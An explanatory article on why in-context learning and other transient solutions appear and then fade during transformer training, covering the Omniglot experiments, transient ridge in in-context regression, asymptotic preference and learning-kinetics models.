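# Why transient solutions fade in neural network training

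## What it means for a learned solution to fade

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each training step measures the network's error on a batch of examples as a single number, the *loss*, which falls as the outputs get closer to the right answers. *Gradient descent*, the standard method for lowering the loss, computes which small change to the weights would reduce it fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process on the next batch.

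A *transient solution* is one that governs a network's behavior for part of training and later stops doing so. A network can learn a working solution, use it for a long stretch of training, and end up computing its answers another way, while its loss falls throughout. Most research on transient solutions dates from 2023 onward and concerns transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

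A transformer is a stack of two kinds of layers. *Attention* layers move information between positions in the input. For each position, a component called a head computes a weighting over the other positions and mixes their contents in those proportions. *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) layers then process each position separately, and much of what a model has memorized seems to be stored in them. Many training recipes also include *weight decay*, which steadily pulls every weight toward zero, so a weight stays large only while the loss keeps pushing it up.

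### The disappearance of in-context learning

In-context learning (ICL) means answering from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. For example, a model learns in context if its input shows an unfamiliar symbol labeled 7 and it answers 7 when the symbol appears again. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. Until 2023, most researchers assumed that a model that had acquired ICL would keep it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that ICL often disappears.

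The experiment uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets with 20 drawings of each character. The network receives eight image-label pairs (the context) and then a ninth image (the query), whose label it must output. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can memorize which label goes with which character. The contexts are "bursty", meaning that items come in clusters. Three of the eight pairs show the query's character and three show a single distractor character, so copying the most common label does not work. The network can get every training sequence right either by finding the label in the context or, after enough training, by recalling it from its weights.

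Training accuracy therefore can't distinguish the two, so the experiment uses two test sets instead. In the ICL evaluator, the context holds four drawings each of two characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for each sequence. Stored associations don't help, and guessing is right 50% of the time. In the IWL evaluator, the characters keep their training labels but the query's character does not appear in the context, so the model can answer only from memory. With 1,600 characters, guessing is right one time in 1,600.

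In the standard run, a 12-layer transformer first became good at the ICL evaluator, peaked, and then slowly got worse. Its IWL score rose slowly over the same period, and the training loss kept falling. The loss could fall even with every training answer correct, because it also depends on how much probability the network gives the right label. The bursty design comes from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), where training in an identical setting ended after 500,000 steps, before ICL had peaked and so too early to see it decline. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps.

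This fading is not overfitting in the usual sense of memorizing individual training examples. The images and labels can combine into more than 10<sup>27</sup> different sequences, and the longest run sampled about 1.6 billion of them, so the same sequence almost never appeared twice, although the associations between characters and their labels did recur. ICL was also adequate to the task in the 2023 runs, because every sequence had a matching example in context. The 2022 work had earlier recorded some fading in runs where part of the training data had no such example, but that is unsurprising because ICL cannot answer those sequences.

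Singh and colleagues then varied the model and the data to see what moved the peak and the decline.

- Depth made no consistent difference. An 18-layer network peaked lower than the 12-layer one, and ICL decayed at a similar rate at every depth.
- More characters gave a higher peak and a gentler decline.
- More drawings per character (10, then 15, then 20) also raised the peak, but the decline got steeper. With the total held at 256,000 image-label pairs, 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each did much better on both counts than 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each.
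- A skewed distribution, with a few common characters and many rare ones, postponed everything, up to a point. The skew followed Zipf's law, in which an item's frequency is proportional to its rank raised to the power −α. At α = 1 the peak came far later and the decline was shallow. At α = 2 ICL never appeared.

Most of these results fit a simple explanation, that ICL lasts longer when the network meets each character less often and so has less chance to memorize it. At α = 2, a handful of characters make up most of the data, and memorizing those few is nearly enough. These changes to the data delayed the decline of ICL but did not prevent it. The same paper reports that a penalty on large weights could stop the decline over the period tested, and that wider networks lost ICL more slowly.

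ICL also fades in setups other than the original arrangement of handwritten characters. Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token embeddings (the vectors by which a language model represents pieces of words) from the LLaMA models, and whenever ICL emerged, it faded sooner than with images. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports the same rise and fall on Omniglot with contexts of only two examples and a different mix of common and rare characters. These are all small models on artificial tasks. The 2023 paper suggests that ordinary language, with its huge vocabulary and Zipfian skew, has the properties that delay fading, which might be why nobody had documented it in a large language model. This is a guess that the paper's experiments could not test.

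### In-context linear regression

No formula gives the output of a perfect in-context learner or a perfect memorizer on the image task, which is a drawback for developing an exact theory. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) provides a second test bed that has formulas for both.

Here a "task" is a hidden vector $w$. The network receives a series of inputs $x_j$ with targets $y_j = w^\top x_j + \varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and must predict the target for the next input, which in effect requires working out $w$ from the examples. Before training, the experimenter draws $M$ task vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$ from a standard normal distribution and builds every training sequence from one of them. $M$ is the *task diversity*. Tasks repeat across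 sequences, but each sequence has new inputs and noise.

Two ideal predictors follow from two assumptions about where tasks come from. If only the $M$ training tasks exist, the best estimate of $w$ is a weighted average of them, in which each task counts according to how well it fits the examples seen so far:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j\right)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(l)\top} x_j\right)^2\right)}$$

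This is the *memorizing predictor*, which the regression literature calls dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. If instead tasks can come from anywhere in the normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks the answer toward zero to allow for noise:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far, $y$ is the list of their targets and $I$ is the identity matrix. This formula is the *generalizing predictor*, which does not use the list of training tasks. In either case, the prediction for a new input is that input multiplied by the estimated $w$.

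The memorizing estimate and the ridge regression estimate can differ widely, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose there are two training tasks, $w = +1$ and $w = -1$, the noise variance is 0.25, and the context holds a single observation, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.6$. The prediction error is 0.4 for task +1 and 1.6 for task −1. Squaring these errors and dividing by $2\sigma^2 = 0.5$ gives 0.32 and 5.12. The exponentials of −0.32 and −5.12 are about 0.726 and 0.006, so task +1 gets 99.2% of the weight, and the memorizing estimate is 0.992 − 0.008 ≈ 0.98. Ridge regression gives 0.6 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.48.

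The better estimate depends on which task generated the observation. If it was a new task, $w = 0.5$, the ridge estimate is off by 0.02 and the memorizing estimate by 0.48. If it was the training task +1, the ridge estimate is off by 0.52 and the memorizing estimate by 0.02. With more observations from $w = 0.5$, the ridge estimate would approach 0.5, but the memorizing estimate would settle at 1 because +1 is the nearest training task.

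Raventós and colleagues used eight dimensions and up to 16 examples per sequence, and mainly studied what a transformer has learned by the end of training. The transformer matched the memorizing predictor when trained on few tasks and ridge when trained on many. For their 8-layer model, the switch came at a threshold between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup> tasks. More training data on the same tasks moved the model toward memorizing below the threshold and toward ridge above it.

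Fading can be seen by tracking a single model through training. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) calls it "forgetting". With between 2<sup>7</sup> and 2<sup>11</sup> training tasks, the model's error on new tasks fell until it matched that of ridge regression, then rose again, ending between the two predictors. With fewer tasks the model never fully generalized, and with more it generalized and continued to do so. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reproduced the pattern and called it "transient ridge". In their two-layer model, with half the noise variance, the full pattern occurred between 16 and 128 tasks, and from 362 tasks upward the model reached ridge and stayed there. Fading therefore occurs in a middle range of task diversity, but that range depends on the model and training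 setup, so the numbers from one paper should not be applied to another.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, define the two predictors for any setting, not just regression, where the training tasks are a finite set drawn from a larger distribution. In one of their settings, the network sees colored balls drawn from an urn and must estimate the mix. The memorizing predictor bases its estimate on which training urns the balls could have come from, and the generalizing predictor counts colors, with a small correction for short sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same order, generalizing first and memorizing later, at intermediate task diversity in the urn problem, in linear regression and in a classification task.

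### Three things that can fade

When a paper reports that a solution faded, it may mean that a test score dropped, that the solution stopped determining the network's output, or that the mechanism that implemented it degraded. These can happen at different times, and one can happen without the others.

The usual evidence that a solution has faded is a falling test score. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the normal practice of tracking accuracy over training on contexts that only ICL can answer. But such a score can stay high after the strategy no longer matters. For example, the 2023 ICL evaluator compares only the outputs 0 and 1, and neither label has a stored association with the characters shown. It therefore measures whether the context can still determine the choice between those labels when no stored association competes with it.

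Finding out which strategy controls the output requires sequences on which the strategies give different answers. Singh and colleagues built some by swapping labels. If character X always had label 23 in training and Y always had 24, the test context shows X with 24 and Y with 23, and the model must then label X. An answer of 24 comes from the context and an answer of 23 from the weights. In a run with 12,800 characters, accuracy on this flipped test rose above one half and then clearly declined, while the ordinary ICL score did not. In the regression setting, the equivalent check measures how far the model's predictions are from those of each of the two ideal predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues combine these distances into a single scale from 0 (generalizing) to 1 (memorizing).

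The flipped test also helped correct the 2023 account of what replaces ICL. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller transformer, with two attention layers and no MLP layers, on contexts of just two image-label pairs. Its accuracy on the pure IWL test barely rose above chance, even at the end of training. But it scored 98.7% on a test where the query's character is missing from the context and its correct label is present but paired with a different character's image. The network was using stored associations to choose among the labels in its context, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). From roughly 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network used both ICL and CIWL, and the flipped test showed control gradually passing from ICL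 to CIWL.

ICL in such a network typically depends on an induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads in successive layers. The first-layer head attends to the previous position, so that each label's representation includes information about the image before it. The second-layer head uses that information to find the label whose image matches the query, and copies that label to the output. When CIWL took over, the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous position and attended to their own instead. The second layer hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, every version from after the initial plateau behaved much as it originally had.

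There may not even be a circuit to take apart. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) reports a similar curve on the regression task from kernel regression, a classical method whose internal features are fixed in advance. Error on new tasks fell and then rose as the amount of training data grew. The match with a transformer's training run is not exact, because the curve is plotted against the number of samples rather than training steps. Even so, it shows that a rise and fall in a test score is not, by itself, evidence that one mechanism has displaced another.

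### Why it comes and why it goes

The best-known change of strategy during training, *grokking*, runs in the opposite direction. A network first memorizes its training examples and only much later arrives at a general solution. Carroll and colleagues describe the standard case, a transformer learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The transformer memorizes the sums in its training set and eventually can do sums it has never seen. Its general solution is simpler than the memorized one and fits the training data no worse. In transient ridge, the later solution is more complicated than the earlier one and fits the training data better. An explanation of fading based only on a tendency toward generality, or only on a tendency toward memorization, will predict the wrong order in one of these cases.

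We have to explain separately why the transient solution appears and why it fades. In the regression task, the fading seems easier to explain. For any finite number of training tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, and training is designed to lower that loss. It is harder to see why a network trained on a fixed list of tasks would ever learn to handle a task that is not on the list, which Turnbull and Simon call "rather paradoxical". Wurgaft and colleagues add that even if a network lacks the capacity to memorize, it could fall short of the optimum in many ways, so it is strange that it lands on the one that matches the true process that generated the tasks. In the image task, the fading also needs explaining, because ICL was already getting every training answer right.

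Carroll and colleagues point out that explaining why a transient solution appears tends to leave its fading unexplained, and vice versa. If memorizing replaces the simpler solution because it is more accurate, it is unclear why the simpler solution appears first. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* tentatively proposes a preference for simple solutions, which would explain why the simpler one appears first but not why the network later abandons it. An explanation also has to cover runs with high task diversity, in which the model reaches ridge regression and stays there for as long as anyone has trained it, even though the memorizing predictor would still have a slightly lower loss.

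## Why the later solution is preferred at the end of training

The *asymptotic preference* of a training run is the solution the network ends up with if it trains long enough. Singh and colleagues used the term in 2023 for the drift toward in-weights learning in the image task. Training runs are finite, so researchers infer the preference from the solution the network is using when a long run stops, and this can mislead. In 2025, for example, Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with MLP layers on 12,800 characters with five drawings of each, and in-context learning faded and then came back.

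Training can favor a solution in the long run because its training loss $L(\theta)$ is lower, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. It can also favor a solution because its weights are smaller, if a penalty on large weights changes the quantity that training minimizes to $L(\theta) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Suppose a memorizing solution has a loss of 0.010 and squared weights that sum to 300, while a general solution has a loss of 0.020 and squared weights that sum to 100. Without a penalty, training favors the memorizing solution. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the totals are 0.040 and 0.030, so training favors the general solution.

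The remaining reason is that a solution may take up a larger share of *parameter space*, the space of all possible weight settings. Many settings compute nearly the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Bayesian statistics gives each region $U$ of parameter space a total weight of

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\varphi(\theta)$ is the plausibility of each setting before training. Suppose one region is ten times as large as another but its loss is 0.01 higher. The larger region has more weight until $n$ reaches about 230, where $e^{0.01n} = 10$, and from then on the region with the lower loss has more. With enough data, then, size decides only between solutions whose losses are equal. Carroll and colleagues, who apply this reasoning to transient ridge, point out that networks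 normally train by gradient descent and not by Bayesian inference, so it is a guide to what training might do and not a derivation.

### The loss gap in regression

In the regression task we can calculate the preference, and it comes from the loss. Let $g$ be the prediction of the memorizing predictor, $f$ the prediction of any other predictor, and $y$ the target. Averaged over the training distribution,

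$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(g-y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big].$$

This holds because $g$ is the average value of $y$ given everything in the context, so the cross term $2(f-g)(g-y)$ averages to zero. The extra loss of ridge regression is therefore the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the memorizing predictor. In the earlier example with two training tasks, the memorizing estimate was 0.98 and the ridge estimate was 0.48. If the next input is 1, ridge regression has about 0.25 more squared error on that context.

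For any finite number of tasks the two predictors differ, so the memorizing predictor has strictly lower loss. As the number of tasks grows, the list of tasks better approximates the normal distribution it was drawn from, and the weighted average over the list approaches the ridge estimate. Carroll and colleagues computed the losses of both ideal predictors and confirmed that the gap between them shrinks. The predictors differ most on short contexts. When tasks are eight-dimensional, fewer than eight examples cannot determine the hidden vector, so a list of possible tasks adds valuable information. With many examples, both predictors can find the right training task without the list.

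Training does not always end at the lowest-loss solution, which in the regression runs is memorization. Runs above the task-diversity threshold stay at ridge. Carroll and colleagues list possible reasons: the network may lack the capacity to memorize so many tasks, the runs may be too short, the network may become less able to learn late in training, or gradient descent may depart from the Bayesian calculation. Their preliminary analysis did not determine which reason is responsible. A network also cannot adopt a lower-loss solution that it cannot compute. Turnbull and Simon make this point about some simplified theoretical models of ICL, which cannot express the memorizing solution and so can never show a general solution fading.

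### Imperfect matching in the image task

In classification, the data can favor either copying a label from the context or recalling it from memory. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* gives a two-label example in which each item has a main label that flips with probability $p < 0.5$. If the context and query labels flip independently, copying is wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$ and recalling the main label is wrong with probability $p$. At $p = 0.1$ the error rates are 18% and 10%, so recall is better. If the context and query labels always flip together, copying is never wrong, while recall is still wrong 10% of the time.

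In the 2023 image task, labels never flip, so neither strategy has such an advantage, but their losses can still differ if one is more confident in the correct label. The training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. A network that always ranks the correct label first has a loss of 0.030 if it gives that label a probability of 97%, and 0.001 if it gives it 99.9%.

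Singh and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that ICL is slightly less confident because attention is soft. An attention head turns similarity scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so every position gets some weight. If the three matching pairs in the context score higher than the other five by $s$, the head puts a fraction

$$\frac{5}{5 + 3e^{s}}$$

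of its weight on wrong labels. At $s = 4$ this is 3%. A larger $s$ reduces the leak but never removes it. Later layers can sharpen the result, so 3% of the attention need not mean 3% of the probability. A stored association from image to label does not require a search through the context, so on this account, cross-entropy keeps falling as the network shifts from the context to its weights.

The discovery of CIWL made the conjecture harder to defend in this form, because CIWL also uses attention to find its label in the context. In the 2025 two-layer network, the second-layer heads put only about 80% of their attention on the correct label, on average, at the end of training. Soft attention alone therefore can't explain why CIWL beats ICL. Singh and colleagues proposed a narrower difference, which is that CIWL matches the query image to a label that is the same every time, while ICL matches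 it to another drawing of the same character, and those drawings vary.

They tested this by removing the variation, an idea that came from a small mathematical model of the two strategies. They made the matching image in the context an exact copy of the query image. Each character still had 20 drawings across the data, so the associations were no easier to memorize than before. In the two-layer network, ICL emerged and persisted, with accuracy rising to 1 and staying there on the flipped test, where the answer from the context differs from the answer from the weights. Singh and colleagues repeated the change in the 12-layer setup of 2023, making all three matching images copies of the query. Accuracy on the flipped test showed no sign of declining.

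The two-layer result is stronger because the comparison run with ordinary data lost ICL completely. In the 12-layer network, ICL fades so slowly that even the comparison run had not lost all of it. Both results show that the quality of the match affects whether ICL lasts, but neither measures the lowest loss each strategy could reach. Exact copies may also make ICL quicker to learn. Singh and colleagues argue that a strategy can persist if it is faster to learn and no worse in the end, so ICL may have lasted in these runs without becoming the better strategy.

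Imperfect matching also cannot be the general cause of fading, because Wurgaft and colleagues found fading in the urn task with a one-layer transformer that never learned induction heads. In that task, as in regression, the memorizing predictor has an advantage because the list of training tasks is finite, regardless of the quality of the attention.

### When stored labels become more accurate

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* turns the comparison into a calculation of how often a network must meet an item before memory beats context. Its model combines two predictors,

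$$f(S) = \alpha(S)\,g(x) + \big(1-\alpha(S)\big)\,h(S),$$

where $S$ is the whole input sequence and $x$ is the query. The in-weights predictor $g$ is a table with a separate entry for each query. The in-context predictor $h$ is a simplified induction head, which averages the labels in the context according to how similar their items are to the query, and adds a small probability $\epsilon$ for every label. The gate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the output depends on each predictor.

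The in-context predictor has an error floor. If $k$ of the $L$ labels in the context are wrong and there are $C$ possible labels, its cross-entropy is at least

$$\frac{k(1-\epsilon C)}{k + (L-k)e^{2\sqrt{B}}} + \epsilon(C-1),$$

where $B$ limits how sharply the head can separate similar items from dissimilar ones. With $L = 8$, $C = 10$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the floor is about 0.028 with one wrong label and 0.19 with five. More training data does not lower it. A larger $B$ would, so the floor rests on an assumption that attention can be only so sharp, much as in the 2023 conjecture.

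The in-weights predictor's error has no such floor if the labels are noise-free. It depends on $n$, the number of times the item has been the query. For a standard estimator that starts every label with half a count, the loss above the best possible falls roughly as $\log n / n$ when labels are noisy. When an item's label never varies, the same estimator's loss is approximately $c/n$, with $c = (C-1)/2$.

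Memory becomes more accurate than context once the in-weights loss $c/n$ falls below the in-context floor $e$, which happens after $n = c/e$ sightings. With ten labels, $c = 4.5$, so if the floor is 0.045, the two are equal at 100 sightings. The in-weights loss is 0.09 after 50 sightings and 0.0225 after 200. A character that is the query in one sequence out of 1,000 reaches 100 sightings after about 100,000 sequences, and a character that is the query in one out of 100,000 takes about 10 million. This fits the finding that ICL lasts longer when there are more characters and each one is rarer. Halving the floor doubles the time memory needs to overtake context. With no floor, memory never overtakes context, which fits the persistence of ICL when the context contains an exact copy of the query.

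The crossing concerns error on new examples, which is not measured directly during training, so the paper relates the two with a regret bound. *Regret* is a learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The paper shows that the regret of the combined model, measured against the best table, is at most the regret of learning the gate plus the regret of learning the table. For common gradient methods, both grow no faster than the square root of the number of examples, so the average excess loss per example shrinks toward zero. Each fresh training example tests the model, because the model makes its prediction before it updates on the answer. In the long run, the gate therefore moves to whichever predictor does better on a given input. A gate that uses total loss since the start will switch somewhat after the crossing, because the in-weights predictor must first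 make up for its early errors.

The theory was tested on real transformers. Two networks were trained as stand-ins for the two predictors, the in-context one only on sequences with a useful context and the in-weights one only on sequences without. A third network was trained on a mixture. On synthetic data with five common and five rare classes, the third network lost ICL as the in-weights stand-in caught up with the in-context one, and sooner on the common classes. When the inputs were so noisy that the in-weights stand-in never caught up, ICL did not fade. One result on handwritten characters went against the theory. With heavy image noise, the mixed network lost ICL as the training set grew, even though the in-weights stand-in never overtook the in-context one.

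In these mixtures, 10% of the sequences had no useful context, which gave memory a built-in advantage. The paper says its theory leaves open the case that Singh and colleagues studied, where both strategies can solve every sequence. In the paper's own runs of that kind, ICL persisted through millions of training steps when the context held a single, always relevant pair. When the context held two pairs of characters and labels, one of which could be irrelevant, ICL weakened after a few million steps but did not vanish. This difference is consistent with the error floor, since ICL cannot pick the wrong label when the context has only one. But the experiments could not confirm this explanation, because there was no reliable way to measure which strategy was better in the end. A network trained to use context may learn to use its weights instead.

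The paper also reports fine-tuning Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorize where eight people live. The prompts then placed each person in an invented city. The original model gave the city in the prompt all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorized city twice and produced a garbled name twice. Memorized facts can thus override the context in a real language model, although eight questions after deliberate fine-tuning are weak evidence about what happens in ordinary pretraining.

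### What a lower final loss leaves unexplained

The later solution's lower final loss explains the direction of the switch. In regression this explanation is solid, because the difference in loss follows from formulas, without observing which solution comes last. In the image task the explanation could be circular. If the only evidence that CIWL has the lower loss is that networks end up using it, the lower loss cannot also explain why they do.

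A lower loss also doesn't explain why the earlier solution has to disappear. In the gated model, $h$ remains intact after the gate shifts away from it, and shifting the gate back would restore ICL at once. In the two-layer transformer, by contrast, the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous position, so the mechanism itself changed. A network with spare capacity could keep both strategies and use whichever is more reliable on each input. Large language models do use both, and in 2023 Singh and colleagues listed how to make the two coexist permanently as an open question. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* suggests a partial explanation for why ICL fades. If the gate must vary smoothly between similar inputs, then inputs on which memory works better will also push it toward memory on nearby inputs where either strategy would work. This could spread the use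 of memory beyond the inputs that need it, but it would still leave $h$ intact.

A lower final loss also doesn't explain why the solution that later fades appears first. The gated model explains this better, because a table is inaccurate for rarely seen items, which gives the context an early advantage. But its analysis does not account for how hard $h$ is to learn. A transformer has to build its induction circuit from scratch, and if that took longer than the $c/e$ sightings that memory needs, ICL would have no period of advantage in which to appear.

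## Learning speed: how a solution that loses in the end can come first

Whether in-context learning (ICL) leads for a time depends on how quickly a transformer builds the attention pattern that ICL requires and how much the transformer memorizes in the meantime. The relative speeds at which a network learns different solutions are its *learning kinetics*. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) calculates how quickly a small network memorizes and how quickly it learns ICL, and argues that ICL can appear simply because it is faster to learn, even when the network has room to memorize everything.

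### A model with two independent parts

Their task simplifies the one with handwritten characters. Before training, the experimenter draws $K$ random vectors, called items, and gives each a fixed label of +1 or −1. A training sequence contains $N$ of these item-label pairs, usually 100, followed by a query, which is one of the same $N$ items without its label. Since the query's label is fixed and always appears in the context, ICL or IWL alone can solve every training sequence. New items test ICL, and training items without a copy in the context test IWL.

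Nguyen and Reddy trained a transformer with one attention layer and a three-layer MLP. One attention layer is enough because each item shares a position with its label, so no earlier layer has to link them. With far fewer than 10,000 item-label pairs, the network memorized them and never acquired ICL, while with far more it acquired ICL and did not memorize. Nguyen and Reddy tested the natural explanation that the network runs out of capacity at about 10,000 pairs.

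They built a minimal model in which an attention term and an MLP term add up to the output:

$$z = \phi(x) + w\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\ell_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j\cdot x}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, x_k\cdot x}}$$

Here $x$ is the query, $x_j$ and $\ell_j$ are the items and labels in the context, and $\phi$ is the MLP, which receives only the query. The model gives the label +1 a probability of $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply attention focuses on items that resemble the query, and $w$ sets how much the retrieved label counts in the output. ICL requires both to be large.

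When the vectors have many components, the product $x_j\cdot x$ is about 1 for the query's copy and about 0 for every other item. The copy's share of the attention is then $e^\beta/(e^\beta + N - 1)$. With 100 items, this share is 1% at $\beta = 0$, 7% at $\beta = 2$ and 60% at $\beta = 5$.

### Why ICL appears abruptly

While $w$ and $\beta$ are small, gradient descent changes them at the rates

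$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta},$$

where $t$ is proportional to the number of training steps. The quantity $c_1$ is the probability that the MLP on its own gives to the wrong label, averaged over the training items. It starts at 1/2 and falls toward 0 as the MLP memorizes. The quantity $c_2$ also depends only on the MLP and lies between 0 and 1.

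Both $w$ and $\beta$ start near zero and grow slowly because of the factor $1/N$. At first $\beta$ barely moves, since its growth rate is proportional to $w$, and focusing the attention improves the output only if the output depends on the retrieved label. But $w$ can grow even without focused attention, because the query is one of the items in the context, which makes its label slightly more likely to be the majority label there. Once $w$ has grown a little, $\beta$ starts to grow, and the factor $e^\beta$ then speeds up the growth of both.

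We can estimate the length of the plateau by ignoring the term $c_2 w$, which is small at first. If $w$ starts at zero and $\beta$ at $\beta_0$, dividing one equation by the other gives $w^2/2 = \beta - \beta_0$. Substituting this into the equation for $\beta$ and integrating gives the time to acquire ICL in a network that memorizes nothing, so that $c_1$ stays at 1/2:

$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$$

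For $N = 100$ and $\beta_0 = 0$, the wait is about 250 units of time. In the same approximation, $\beta$ reaches only 0.25 halfway through the wait and 2 after 95% of it, when the copy still gets 7% of the attention. Most of the rise happens in roughly the last twentieth of the wait, so a plot of ICL accuracy shows a long plateau and then a jump.

The waiting time depends exponentially on the starting value $\beta_0$. Starting at −0.5 makes it 2.7 times as long as starting at +0.5. Random starting values should therefore produce a long-tailed distribution of waiting times, in which a few runs take far longer than the rest.

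### Explaining away

The two parts of the minimal model share no weights, and neither can block the other's output. They compete because they learn from the same error. With cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the total output $z$ equals the probability the network gives to the wrong label, and this gradient reaches both parts. When one part confidently gives the right answer, the other has little error left to learn from. This is called *explaining away*.

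Early in training, the attention term contributes almost nothing, so the MLP memorizes as fast as it would alone. As it memorizes, $c_1$ falls, which slows the growth of both $w$ and $\beta$. If the MLP memorizes the whole dataset before the plateau ends, ICL never appears.

If ICL appears first, the effect reverses. The loss is then approximately

$$L \approx \left\langle e^{-\phi^{+}}\right\rangle e^{-w},$$

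where $\phi^{+}$ is the MLP's output in favor of the correct label and the brackets denote an average over the training items. The gradient that drives memorization now carries the factor $e^{-w}$. For example, at $w = 5$ the network gives the wrong label a probability of only 0.7% on an item that the MLP knows nothing about, compared with 50% at the start of training. The MLP still memorizes, but very slowly. ICL can therefore last a long time in a network that would have memorized the data quickly without it.

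### The race condition

Because memorization slows the growth of ICL, the waiting time must take the changing value of $c_1$ into account. Nguyen and Reddy do this by replacing elapsed time with

$$I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'.$$

This works like a clock that runs at normal speed while the MLP knows nothing and slows down as it memorizes. ICL appears when the clock reaches $t_{\text{ICL}}$, so it appears only if

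$$t_{\text{ICL}} < I_K(\infty).$$

The right-hand side is the total time the clock would ever show if the MLP were learning alone. It measures how long the MLP takes to memorize $K$ pairs.

Suppose $t_{\text{ICL}}$ is 250 and $c_1$ decays exponentially, as $\tfrac12 e^{-t/T}$, so $I_K(\infty) = T$. If $T = 200$, ICL never appears. If $T = 300$, it appears at time 538, and if $T = 1{,}000$, at time 288. ICL arrives very late only when $T$ is barely above 250, so most runs should either acquire it fairly early or not at all.

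A network can satisfy the race condition because it cannot memorize the data. In that case $c_1$ does not fall fast enough for the integral to converge, so ICL always appears in the end. The network may have too little capacity, or the data may contain so many rare items that some are always left to memorize. Nguyen and Reddy call such a network capacity-constrained. But a network that could memorize everything can also satisfy the condition, if memorizing takes longer than acquiring ICL. Both networks generalize when the data are diverse, so we can't tell from the final accuracy which explanation is right.

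The way to find out is to measure $c_1$. Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs without any attention layer on datasets of 500 to 50,000 pairs. In every case $c_1$ fell fast enough for $I_K(\infty)$ to be finite, so they concluded that capacity did not set the threshold in their network. The memorization time followed a scaling law,

$$I_K(\infty) \propto K^{\nu}, \qquad \nu \approx 0.7,$$

so ten times as many pairs take about five times as long to memorize. The exponent is a measurement, and Nguyen and Reddy know of no theory that predicts it.

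### Tests on the full transformer

At the threshold $K^*$, the two times are equal. One is proportional to $N$ and the other to $K^{0.7}$, so $K^*$ should be proportional to $N^{1/0.7} = N^{1.43}$. Doubling the context length should multiply the threshold by 2.7. Nguyen and Reddy trained the original transformer, not the minimal model, with many combinations of $N$ and $K$, and measured an exponent of 1.41.

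This is the best evidence for the theory, because the 0.7 comes from MLPs that never received a context, while the 1.41 comes from separate experiments on whole transformers. A capacity limit alone would not explain why the threshold rises with $N$, since a longer context does not add labels to memorize.

To test the waiting time on its own, Nguyen and Reddy drew a new dataset at every training step, which left nothing to memorize. The median time to acquire ICL rose in proportion to the context length $N$, across about 100 random seeds per length, and the acquisition times had the predicted long-tailed distribution. A two-layer transformer gave the same results. Nguyen and Reddy also ran about 250 seeds close to the threshold, with $K = 9{,}666$. Most of these runs either acquired ICL early or had not acquired it when training stopped at about 450,000 steps.

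Another test removed the majority label, the hint that starts $w$ growing, by giving every context exactly 50 labels of each kind. The theory then allows a poor alternative solution in which $w$ and $\beta$ both become negative. The head attends slightly less to the query's copy than to the other items, which have one more incorrect label than correct ones. Its output therefore favors the incorrect label, and the negative $w$ reverses this. With balanced labels, many more runs failed to acquire ICL, and some settled on intermediate solutions.

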